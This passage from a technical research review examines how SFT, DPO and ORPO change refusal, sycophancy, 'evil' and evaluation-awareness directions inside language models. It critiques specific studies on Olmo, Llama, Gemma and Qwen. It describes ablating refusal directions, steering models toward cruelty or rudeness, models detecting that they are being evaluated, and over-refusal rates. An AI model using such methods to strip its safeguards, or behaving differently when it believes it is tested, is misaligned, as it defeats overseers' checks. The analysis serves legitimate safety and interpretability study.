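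One possible explanation is the model's age. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before ChatGPT's release, while the Qwen and Gemma data may include ChatGPT replies. Developers also shape pretraining data deliberately. The technical report for Qwen2, a later model in the Qwen series, describes adding instruction data to pretraining, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. LLaMA 1 is also weaker than Gemma 2, and three pairs are too few to establish which of these differences matters.

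The refusal rate of a base model also depends heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare template of "User" and "Assistant". With an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. In the small model above, changing $p^+$ from 0.13 to 1 gives two directions with a cosine of 0.79, assuming no refusals of harmless requests. Changing the template could therefore appear to rotate a base model's refusal direction without any training. The 21% that Du and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B likewise depends on both the model and their template.

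### What a released pair leaves open

Even a well-measured difference between a base model and its chat version has many possible causes. Llama 2 Chat went through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so the changes that Panickssery and colleagues attribute to RLHF may have happened earlier. Identifying the stage that produced them requires successive checkpoints from a single training run.

Separating the effect of the data from that of the training objective is harder still. Developers of chat models change the prompts, responses, chat template and loss together, and often don't publish the data. If a refusal direction changes, the cause could be a preference loss that penalised harmful answers, or several thousand new examples of polite refusals, which SFT would also have learned from. Comparing many released pairs doesn't solve this, because developers who use DPO also tend to differ from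 those who don't in their data, base models and safety policies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* avoids some of these confounds with a controlled comparison of training methods that includes base and tuned refusal directions.

A result showing no change after tuning is easier to interpret than one showing a change, because it doesn't require knowing the stages of post-training. The truth direction of Llama 3.1 8B still works in Meta's instruct model, so Meta's post-training as a whole left that direction usable for statements of this kind.

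## Directions followed through successive training checkpoints

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version can show that a direction changed, but not when. A few open model families also include intermediate checkpoints. For Olmo 3 7B, the Allen Institute releases one roughly every 4 billion tokens of pretraining, as well as the models produced by SFT, DPO and RLVR. Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, comes with a checkpoint about every 210 billion tokens. All the models in such a series descend from the same weights, so researchers can look for the stage at which a direction appears, turns or loses its effect.

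A series of checkpoints also shows how much a measurement fluctuates. A 15-point drop after DPO is weaker evidence that DPO changed the score if the same score often moves by 15 points between checkpoints within one stage of pretraining, when the objective stays the same.

### Four traits in Olmo 3 7B

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed the directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). They used 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, most of them early in pretraining, and then the SFT, DPO and final RLVR models.

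Base models don't reliably obey instructions like "be flattering", so the researchers had them continue third-person text about a character called Alex. One description makes Alex agree with everyone he meets, and its opposite makes him value honesty over approval. Each prompt adds an unfinished sentence, such as one where a friend asks Alex about a business idea. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 pairs of prompts per trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the intended trait, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both. The trait's vector $v$ is the difference of means over these continuations, with activations averaged over the generated tokens.

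To steer a model, they added the vector at one layer, scaled to a multiple $c$ of that model's average activation length, much as Scherbakov and colleagues did. For most traits in Olmo, they set $c$ to about 0.5. They then measured how much steering raised the average trait score on 20 new situations, with ten continuations of each.

The first two checkpoints gave no vectors because their text was too incoherent or showed too little of the traits. At 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the procedure produced vectors for three traits. Steering that same checkpoint with them raised the evil score by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9. Humour took longer, and even in the final base model its vector raised the humour score by only 5.3 points. The traits may well have had directions before 12.6 billion tokens that the method missed, since it can't find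 a vector until the model writes coherent text.

As controls, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered five checkpoints with random directions and with vectors computed after randomly flipping the labels of the continuations. At the same layer and strength, these controls had almost no effect, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. The early effects are therefore specific to the traits.

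A direction that already steers a model may still change considerably with further training. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe on Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps (about 42 billion tokens) to 0.151 at the end of the main pretraining stage and 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training lowered it further. The earliest trait vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and most of that change happened early.

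The model's representations probably moved less than the cosine of 0.3 suggests. Each checkpoint wrote its own continuations, so the vectors also reflect changes in the text. For example, the evil continuations showed more pleasure in cruelty as pretraining went on. The earliest vectors are probably also noisy, since few continuations from such weak models pass the filter. The cosines are not corrected for this sampling error.

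### Transfer to the tuned models

Next, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the base checkpoints' vectors to the three tuned models. The table compares how much these vectors and vectors estimated in each tuned model increased the trait score, which is out of 100.

| Trait | Source of the vector | SFT model | DPO model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Tuned model itself | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
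| | Final base model | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| | Earliest usable checkpoint | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Sycophantic | Tuned model itself | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| | Final base model | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| | Earliest usable checkpoint | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Humorous | Tuned model itself | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| | Final base model | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| | Earliest usable checkpoint | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Impolite | Tuned model itself (different layer and strength) | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
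| | Final base model | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| | Earliest usable checkpoint | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Vectors from the final base model raised all four traits in all three tuned models, so the tuned models still respond to directions that formed before post-training. The steering effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell most at the DPO stage, which the researchers attribute to preference data that penalise harmful content. They conclude that pretraining creates the direction and post-training only adjusts its strength.

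The evidence is much weaker for the earliest vectors, except for sycophancy. The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect on the final model, but the effect was only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The earliest sycophancy vector added 4.7 points, two thirds of the 7.1 that the final base vector added.

The Apertus results are broadly similar. The earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already gave usable vectors for evil and impoliteness. In the tuned Apertus model, vectors from the end of pretraining raised sycophancy by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7, but evil by only 4.5. Evil had transferred best in Olmo's final model. Vectors therefore transfer from base to tuned models in both families, but how well a given trait transfers depends on the model. The experiment includes only one tuned Apertus model, so it can't show whether DPO matters most in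 Apertus.

### Why a low cosine can go with successful transfer

The earliest sycophancy vector had two thirds of the final base vector's effect, although the earliest vectors generally had low cosine similarity to the final ones. The sycophancy direction may have rotated less than those of the other traits, since its vectors stayed closest to their starting point in a two-dimensional plot of all the vectors.

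The same pattern is clearer in a comparison within one model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues estimated the final base model's evil vector from dialogues and from short stories, as well as from descriptions. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, but they raised the evil score by similar amounts (9.9 to 12.8 points), averaged over all three kinds of test prompt. Noise may partly explain the low cosines, because only 14% of the dialogue pairs and 28% of the story pairs passed the filter, compared with 72% for descriptions. The vectors also differed in ways that a single evil score doesn't measure. For instance, the dialogue vector produced very little sadism.

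A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model's own vector is $(1, 0)$ and an older one is $(0.30, 0.95)$, which gives a cosine of 0.30. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the older vector has 30% of the effect of the model's own. But if they respond to the first coordinate plus 0.73 times the second, the older vector's effect is

$$0.30 + 0.73 \times 0.95 \approx 0.99$$

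and the two vectors steer almost equally well. Even in the less favourable case, making the older vector about three times as long would close the gap, as long as the response stays linear. So successful steering shows that a vector has a component to which the later layers respond. It doesn't show that two vectors are the same.

A direction can also stay almost fixed while its effect changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* estimated a direction at each training stage of Olmo 3 Think, the version tuned for long reasoning, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final model had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction.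 Yet steering increased the models' mentions of being tested by a larger amount after each successive stage. The high cosines were measured for one narrow contrast, and any quirk in the 16 pairs affects every estimate in the same way. Even so, comparing angles alone would have missed the change in steering's effect after SFT.

### Strength or direction

The claim that post-training changes only a trait's strength depends on steering results, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues report no cosines between base and tuned vectors. These results still allow a rough test. If the later layers respond more weakly, the base vector and the tuned model's own vector should lose the same share of their effects, but if the direction has rotated, the base vector should lose a larger share.

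For evil, the base vector had 74% of the effect of the tuned model's own vector after SFT and 73% after DPO. The shares were 28% and 29% for humour, and 24% and 30% for sycophancy. DPO therefore did not weaken the effects of the base vectors noticeably more than those of the tuned models' own vectors, which is consistent with a change in strength.

The SFT stage fits the claim less well. If only the strength had changed by then, the base vector should have worked about as well as the SFT model's own. It nearly did for evil, but it had only about a quarter of the effect for sycophancy and humour. SFT may have rotated these directions, or third-person stories about Alex may give a vector poorly suited to a chat model answering in its own voice. Estimating both vectors from the same fixed texts would help distinguish between these explanations.

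The drop at DPO also needs a different explanation from the one the researchers give. The final base vectors lost 48% of their effect for evil, 49% for impoliteness and 51% for humour, but only 21% for sycophancy. Preference data are unlikely to penalise humour as harmful. DPO may have made the model harder to steer in general, perhaps because it settled more firmly into one style of answer. Steering with unrelated vectors, such as one for a topic, would test this.

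The effect of the model's own sycophancy vector fell by 15 points at DPO, but this is weak evidence that DPO did anything, because the effect had fluctuated more than that during the main stage of pretraining. It rose from 7 points at 210 billion tokens to 42 at 415 billion, then fell to 14 by 3 trillion. The evidence is stronger for evil. Its effect also fell by 15 points at DPO, but had varied by only 10 points, between 10 and 20, from 29 billion tokens to the end of pretraining.

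The impoliteness results depended heavily on the settings. The SFT model's own vector raised impoliteness by only 2.5 points, which the researchers attribute to the polite examples in the SFT data. But the base model's vector, applied to the same SFT model at a later layer and with 1.5 times the strength, raised it by 20 points, so SFT hadn't removed the model's capacity for rudeness. The SFT model's own vector may have been a poor estimate, since a polite model writes few rude replies to estimate it from.

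Testing at one fixed strength can also mislead. Suppose steering starts to work in one model at $c = 0.3$ and rises steadily to its maximum of 40 points at 0.5, while in another it starts at 0.45 and rises steadily to the same maximum at 0.65. At $c = 0.5$, the effects are 40 and 10 points, but at $c = 0.7$ they are equal. Neither test alone would show that the two models differ only in the strength they need.

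A vector that still works after tuning may need to be applied several times more strongly, and Apertus may be an example. In the last pretraining checkpoint, the impoliteness vector raised the trait by 22 points at $c = 0.15$. In the tuned model, the same vector raised it by 29 points at $c = 0.70$. The researchers chose each strength to keep the text coherent, so the ratio between the two doesn't measure sensitivity directly.

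Behavioural tests also suggest that training changes more than overall strength. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) gave 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages an initial verdict on a moral question, then had a user disagree. Olmo 3 7B often gave way even before post-training. A user's opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the main pretraining stage, and by 59 points shortly after midtraining introduced instruction data.

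The questions on which the model gave way to pressure changed much later. Huang and Cai predicted the final Instruct model's response to pressure on each question, and measured how much an earlier checkpoint's responses improved a prediction based on answers given without pressure. Responses from pretraining checkpoints removed at most 15% of the remaining error, compared with 53% for the SFT checkpoint and 92% for the DPO checkpoint. If post-training had only increased or decreased sycophancy overall, the base model's pattern across questions should have predicted the final model's responses better. The direction could still have remained the same while different questions produced large projections along it.

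### Refusal in OLMo 2 1B

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared refusal directions in five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the models after SFT and DPO, and two later models, ending with the final Instruct version. Each direction is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, with 60 harmful ones taken from AdvBench. At each layer, Labunets ablated the checkpoint's own direction and used a classifier model to count how many refusals disappeared.

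The base model hardly refused anything, and ablating the direction made almost no difference. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every harmful prompt. Across layers, the SFT model's direction already pointed almost the same way as the final model's, and ablating it removed some of the refusals. But ablation had a much larger effect in the DPO model and the two after it.

The ablation result doesn't show that the base model lacks a refusal direction, because ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't make. Labunets leaves open the possibility that the base model represents refusal in some other way. Adding a direction would be a better test, and doing so did induce refusals in Qwen and Gemma base models. The trait experiments added vectors while the refusal experiment removed them, so we can't infer from comparing them that the traits form in pretraining and refusal only in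 SFT.

The high similarity from SFT onwards is easier to interpret because all four tuned models refuse nearly all harmful prompts. Their estimated directions should therefore mix recognizing harm and preparing to refuse in about the same proportions, unlike the base model's. The estimated direction could change at SFT and then stay about the same even if the model's representation of refusal never changed.

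That account doesn't explain why ablation works better after DPO. The SFT model may encode the decision to refuse along several directions, so that removing one leaves enough of the decision intact, and DPO may then concentrate it in fewer. Du and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama 3.1 8B, where ablation worked far better in Meta's instruct model than in the SFT model. But that SFT model is Tülu 3, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, describes an SFT dataset adapted from Tülu 3. The resistance to ablation in both SFT models could therefore come from that data rather than from SFT as a method. Labunets links more varied refusal wording to weaker ablation, which is one way the data could matter.

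Labunets estimated and tested each direction on the same prompts, so the size of the effect on new prompts is unknown. Labunets also studied only one small model and did not swap vectors between stages. Since the SFT and DPO directions are nearly the same, a swap would probably show that the models differ in how much they depend on the direction, but nobody has tested this.

In all three sets of experiments, the effect of a direction changed between SFT and DPO. It grew for refusal and evaluation awareness, where the direction hardly moved, and shrank for evil and humour, where the angle between the SFT and DPO directions is unknown. Comparing the two checkpoints by cosine alone would therefore miss much of the change between them.

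### New data at every stage

The DPO stage of OLMo 2, like that of Tülu 3, introduces new text as well as a new loss. The preference data include responses that the developers sampled from trial versions of their own SFT models, and synthetic comparisons built for this stage. Labunets calls the comparison between checkpoints descriptive because they differ in objectives, data and optimisation histories.

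The effect of DPO also depends on the training that came before it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of a model, each trained on different data in the last part of pretraining. After SFT, the branches were within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Their refusal rates diverged when all six were then trained with the same DPO recipe. The F statistic, which compares the differences between branches with the variation between repeated runs, rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 during DPO. A series of checkpoints would correctly show that the divergence arose during DPO, but the cause was the difference in pretraining data, which had barely affected refusal until then.

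## Experiments that vary the training method

Both the loss and the training text change between released SFT and DPO checkpoints. Researchers can separate their effects by training the models themselves, starting every run from the same weights, using the same prompts, and changing one part of the training at a time.

Suppose each prompt in a dataset has a candid reply that people preferred and a flattering one that they rejected. One run fine-tunes the base model on the candid replies. Another uses ORPO, which trains on the same candid replies and also penalises the flattering ones. If the two runs give different sycophancy directions, the cause is either the penalty on the flattering replies or chance. Repeating each run with new random seeds shows how much chance contributes. A further ORPO run could swap the labels on a random half of the pairs. It would process the same text without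 learning a consistent preference, so comparing it with the ordinary ORPO run would show the effect of consistent labels.

The experiments so far fall short of this design, but they do compare training methods more directly than released models allow.

### SFT, reasoning and ORPO on three models

Nguyen and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: plain SFT, ORPO, and SFT on replies that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe ("reasoning SFT" below). They updated all the weights, with a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 128 examples and three passes over the data.

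The training data was only partly fixed, although the paper describes it as fixed. Both SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so the researchers matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data, which gave them 11,179 training examples. This set seems to contain no ordinary instructions. If so, the ORPO models were trained on 2.8 times as many safety examples as the SFT models, in about 260 weight updates instead of 470. A difference between SFT and ORPO could therefore come from the data as easily as from the loss.

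The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is cleaner because both use the same prompts. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the models trained on it also learned from extra text from another model. The paper says all training started from base models, but it also calls Qwen3 8B a reasoning model with a thinking mode, so its "base" version may already have had some post-training.

The researchers tested each model on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which combine harmful requests with seven styles of attack, including asking directly. Attack success is the share of prompts for which a safety classifier judged the reply harmful. They measured over-refusal by searching for refusal phrases in the replies to 250 harmless XSTest prompts that can sound dangerous. Lower is better in every column.

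| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | StrongREJECT attack success (%) | XSTest over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
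| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

The ORPO models resisted attacks much better than the SFT models and refused fewer harmless prompts. So they were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more likely to refuse in general. The improvement may come from the penalty on harmful replies or from the larger supply of safety examples.

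Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. They also fixed the random seed for training, so the results don't show how much another seed would change them.

### The refusal directions after each kind of training

For every model, Nguyen and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts at each layer. SFT, ORPO and reasoning SFT each moved this direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction.

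In Gemma, all three tuned directions became more similar in layers 13 to 21. The cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell slowly from 0.80 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. Convergence was weakest in Llama.

The cosine of 0.72 probably reflects a real difference between the two directions, because it is below the noise ceiling, the cosine expected between two independent estimates of the same direction. The bootstrap cosines in Gemma were above 0.9. A value of 0.9 implies a ceiling of about 0.89 if they compare pairs of resamples, or about 0.77 if they compare each resample with the full set. The observed cosine is below both, even though using the same prompts in both models should have raised it. Differences are much harder to interpret in the early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen models, where the estimates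 are noisier.

The resemblance between SFT and ORPO is expected, since the ORPO loss contains the SFT loss. Reasoning SFT gives a different direction, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because training on reasoning creates a distinct way of computing refusals. A simpler explanation may be that these models compute the refusal later, after they start reasoning. A model trained to reason first will begin its reasoning whether the prompt is harmful or not. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, their difference of means will therefore contain the recognition of harm but, as in a base model, little preparation to refuse.

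This explanation does not fully account for the Llama results. Llama often skipped the reasoning on direct harmful requests, yet its direction after reasoning SFT was still the outlier of the three. Estimating the direction again from activations just after the reasoning ends would test the explanation in Gemma and Qwen.

The researchers also measured how long the difference of means is relative to the activations. If $r^{(l)}$ is the difference at layer $l$ and $\mu^{(l)}$ the average length of an activation there, the normalised direction is

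$$\hat r^{(l)} = \frac{r^{(l)}}{\mu^{(l)}}$$

A length of 0.3 means that the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts is 30% as long as a typical activation. After SFT and ORPO, this length peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama and 22 to 30 of Qwen, then declined. After reasoning SFT, it rose gradually through the network, which also fits a decision that comes later in the text. In Gemma, the length after ORPO kept growing into the late layers. The researchers suspect that ORPO interacts with Gemma's training by distillation from a larger model, but they call this an assumption.

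### Similar directions, different resistance to attack

In Llama, StrongREJECT attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time after SFT and 1.2% after ORPO, although these two methods have the more similar directions. This may be because the directions come from plain harmful requests, while most of the attacks disguise their requests. Against the SFT model, role-play attacks succeeded 65% of the time and several other styles about 20 to 30%. The two models may share a direction but differ in how far a disguised request moves their activations along it. One could check this by projecting the activations for each attack style onto both directions.

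The models could also differ in which components produce the refusal. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the preference for a refusal token over a compliant one moved towards its value on the harmless prompt. In Llama's SFT model, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal, with a score of −0.33. In the ORPO model, the same head scored −0.15, and the feed-forward components had more diffuse effects. The head's weaker suppression may explain the ORPO model's stronger refusals, but the researchers didn't test whether weakening the head in the SFT model closes the gap.

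In Gemma's ORPO model, steering away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% and hardly changed attack success. In Llama's SFT model, steering towards refusal reduced accuracy on a four-choice knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the strength reduced it to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that safety and general ability overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma. The evidence for this is weak because they used the same range of strengths in both models without adjusting for activation length.

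Each model was steered only with its own direction. Adding the SFT direction to the ORPO model, and the ORPO direction to the SFT model, would show whether two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.72 are interchangeable in practice.

### ORPO beside DPO

A comparison that includes DPO suggests that ORPO is a poor stand-in for preference tuning in general. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used SFT, ORPO, DPO and SimPO (which, like ORPO, uses no reference model) to teach three models that accept images and text to decline questions that can't be answered from an image. The table shows how often each version declined when asked 900 such questions.

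| Model | Untuned (%) | SFT (%) | ORPO (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 38.9 |

ORPO changed behaviour about as much as SFT did, probably because it also trains the model to imitate the preferred replies. DPO and SimPO have no imitation term and usually changed behaviour much less, though DPO had a large effect on the Qwen model. Refusal rates alone overstate the success of SFT and ORPO. After training with these methods, up to a third of the smallest model's replies combined refusal language with an attempt to answer.

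Suresh and colleagues estimated refusal directions only in the untuned models, so their results don't show how the four methods affect a direction. They compared unanswerable questions that a model declined with ones it tried to answer, matched by type of question. This contrast is useful because it ties the direction to the model's behaviour instead of to a label on the prompt. Adding the direction raised refusals by 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the instructions.

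Repeating this in the tuned models would be harder. Qwen2.5-VL attempted only 5% of the questions after SFT, which leaves about 46 examples on the attempted side of the contrast.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

An older experiment looked inside a DPO model in much more detail. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019, to make it write less toxic text. They started from the structure of the feed-forward component. If $x$ is the activation it receives, its output is

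$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each term is one neuron. The key vector $k_i$ determines which activations switch the neuron on, and the neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function, not the logistic function of the DPO loss.

To find neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or not, and it was 94% accurate. They then selected the value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Many of these vectors raised the probability of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction reduced it to 0.245.

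DPO reduced the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every parameter vector in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons became less active because their inputs had shifted in a fairly consistent direction, away from the regions that activate them.

This shift came from tiny changes in many earlier neurons. GPT-2's activation function gives a slightly negative output for most inactive neurons. If training moves the value vector of such a neuron slightly in one direction, the residual stream shifts in the opposite direction because the output is negative. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have an output of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.001 along some direction. Together they shift the residual stream by $10{,}000 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.001) = 1$ along that direction, although each value vector has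 barely changed.

The researchers concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text instead of removing it. To test this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above that of the original model. This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by lowering their activations, since the same change might produce toxic text in almost any version of the model. A more direct test would set these neurons' activations in the original GPT-2 to their values after DPO, change nothing else, and measure how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduces. The rest would have to come from other neurons, or from the shift itself acting on the output.

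The setting was also unusually favourable to a clear result, because Lee and colleagues generated the toxic replies for training by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to find the toxic neurons. Preference data for a chat model, by contrast, cover many behaviours at once. The researchers suggest that the weights changed so little because DPO penalises drift from the reference model. If so, the same pattern may not appear with ORPO, which has no reference model.

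### DPO as an added vector

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO shifts all activations in roughly the same direction, and that it therefore teaches a model how to behave but not "what to believe". If they are right, a single steering vector could perhaps replace DPO.

The argument is exact in one special case. Let $h$ be the final hidden state for a prompt, and let $e_t$ be the output vector for token $t$. The model's log-probability for that token is

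$$\log \pi(t \mid x) = h^\top e_t - \log \sum_k e^{h^\top e_k}$$

Suppose the preferred and rejected replies are single tokens, $w$ and $l$. The sum over all tokens is the same for both, so it cancels in the difference:

$$\log \pi(w \mid x) - \log \pi(l \mid x) = h^\top v, \qquad v = e_w - e_l$$

With $c$ for the same difference in the reference model, the DPO loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(h^\top v - c))$, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Its gradient is

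$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -\beta\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(h^\top v - c))\big]\, v$$

The factor in brackets is one half at the start of training and shrinks as the model learns the preference. The direction is that of $v$ for every prompt, so the loss always pulls the hidden state towards the preferred token's output vector and away from the rejected token's.

The result becomes less simple with longer replies. Once two replies differ by a token, the model processes the rest of each in a different context, and the sums no longer cancel. At a position in the preferred reply where the next token is $t$, the log-probability rises fastest along

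$$e_t - \sum_k \pi(k)\, e_k$$

which depends on the token and on everything else that the model considers likely there. A dataset with thousands of replies therefore pulls in many directions. They add up to one dominant vector only if most of them are similar, as they might be when every preferred reply begins with "I can't".

Training also changes hidden states only indirectly, through the weights. If DPO trained only the last weight matrix $W$, with $h = Wz$, a small step on one prompt would add a multiple of the same $v$ to another prompt's hidden state, in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' inputs $z$. In practice DPO changes every layer. At an earlier layer the gradient is $J^\top v$, where the prompt-dependent matrix $J$ describes how a small change there affects the final hidden state. If $v = (1, 1)$ and the later layers pass on only the first coordinate for one prompt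 and only the second for another, the gradients at the earlier layer are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are perpendicular. *MetaSteer* (2026), a later paper on steering, accordingly limits the exact result to a single pair of tokens and treats the added vector as a local linear approximation. This approximation is likely to work best in the last few layers, where little computation remains before the output.

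Raina and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, which they tuned with DPO on two public preference datasets. Adding $v$ to the untuned model's hidden states improved its replies up to a moderate strength, but stronger additions made the text worse. This is weak evidence about DPO, because adding $\lambda v$ raises the log-odds of the preferred token by $\lambda \|v\|^2$ in any model. Their reverse test is more informative. They averaged $v$ over the dataset and subtracted the average from the DPO model, which brought its behaviour most of the way back to that of the untuned model. They also report that the changes in layers 22 to 30 were nearly rank one, meaning they lay almost entirely along one direction.

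These results support a simple description of DPO's effect on that model's output, but not the conclusion about belief, because a vector can reverse a change in behaviour even if training also changed other things.

The added-vector account also makes a prediction about concept directions. If DPO added the same vector $b$ to every activation at a layer, the difference of means would stay exactly the same:

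$$(\mu^+ + b) - (\mu^- + b) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

If DPO added a vector $b$ equally to flattering and candid text, only the average position would change, and the concept direction $d$ would stay the same. If DPO added $b$ more strongly to flattering text, with average strengths $a^+$ for flattering and $a^-$ for candid text, the new direction would be $d + (a^+ - a^-)\,b$. The near-identical evaluation-awareness directions before and after DPO in Olmo 3 Think fit the equal case. The rotations that Nguyen and colleagues found don't contradict it, because ORPO includes an imitation loss and their models started from base weights, not from an SFT model.

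### Turning between layers, concept by concept

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference tuning affects some concepts more than others, which a uniform shift would not do. The paper compares instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are released checkpoints, so the comparison lacks the controls of the training experiments above.

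Their main measure, T1, describes how activations change from one layer to the next within a single model. For a prompt with $T$ tokens, let $C_\ell$ be the matrix of activations at layer $\ell$, one row per token, after subtracting the average row. Then

$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\, C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1}, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^\top}{2}, \qquad \text{T1}_\ell = \|S_\ell\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If layer $\ell+1$ only rescales the activations, $M_\ell$ is symmetric and T1 is zero. If it rotates them, T1 is generally positive. The researchers computed T1 for prompts about 18 concepts in both versions of each model and took the difference.

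The average change was 1.74 for normative concepts, such as justice, and 1.47 for factual ones. Because T1 subtracts the average over tokens, a vector that training adds equally to all of them can't change it. But T1 doesn't compare directions between the two models. A different T1 for "justice" doesn't mean that its direction changed, and two models with the same T1 could represent it along perpendicular directions.

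T1 can be nonzero without any rotation, although Saha and colleagues intend it to measure only rotation. Suppose the activations have variances of 4 and 1 in two coordinates, and the next layer multiplies them by the matrix with rows $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. T1 is then 1.06, even though this matrix only stretches one diagonal and shrinks the other, without rotating anything.

The results also have problems. "War", which the benchmark classes as factual, changed more than any other concept. The researchers take this to mean that T1 tracks sensitive framing instead of the benchmark's labels, but it also weakens the contrast between normative and factual concepts. Elsewhere they give the changes as 0.002 to 0.008 on a baseline of about 0.98, evidently on a different scale from the figures of 1.74 and 1.47.

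More seriously, the paper's appendix lists the same checkpoint as both the instruction-tuned and the preference-tuned version of Mistral, and does the same for Llama. In the paper's own check, comparing a model with itself gave changes below 0.0001, but the reported changes for these two pairs are 0.0016 to 0.0078, so either the list or the measurements are wrong. That leaves OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 as the usable pairs.

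## Movement of activations along a fixed direction

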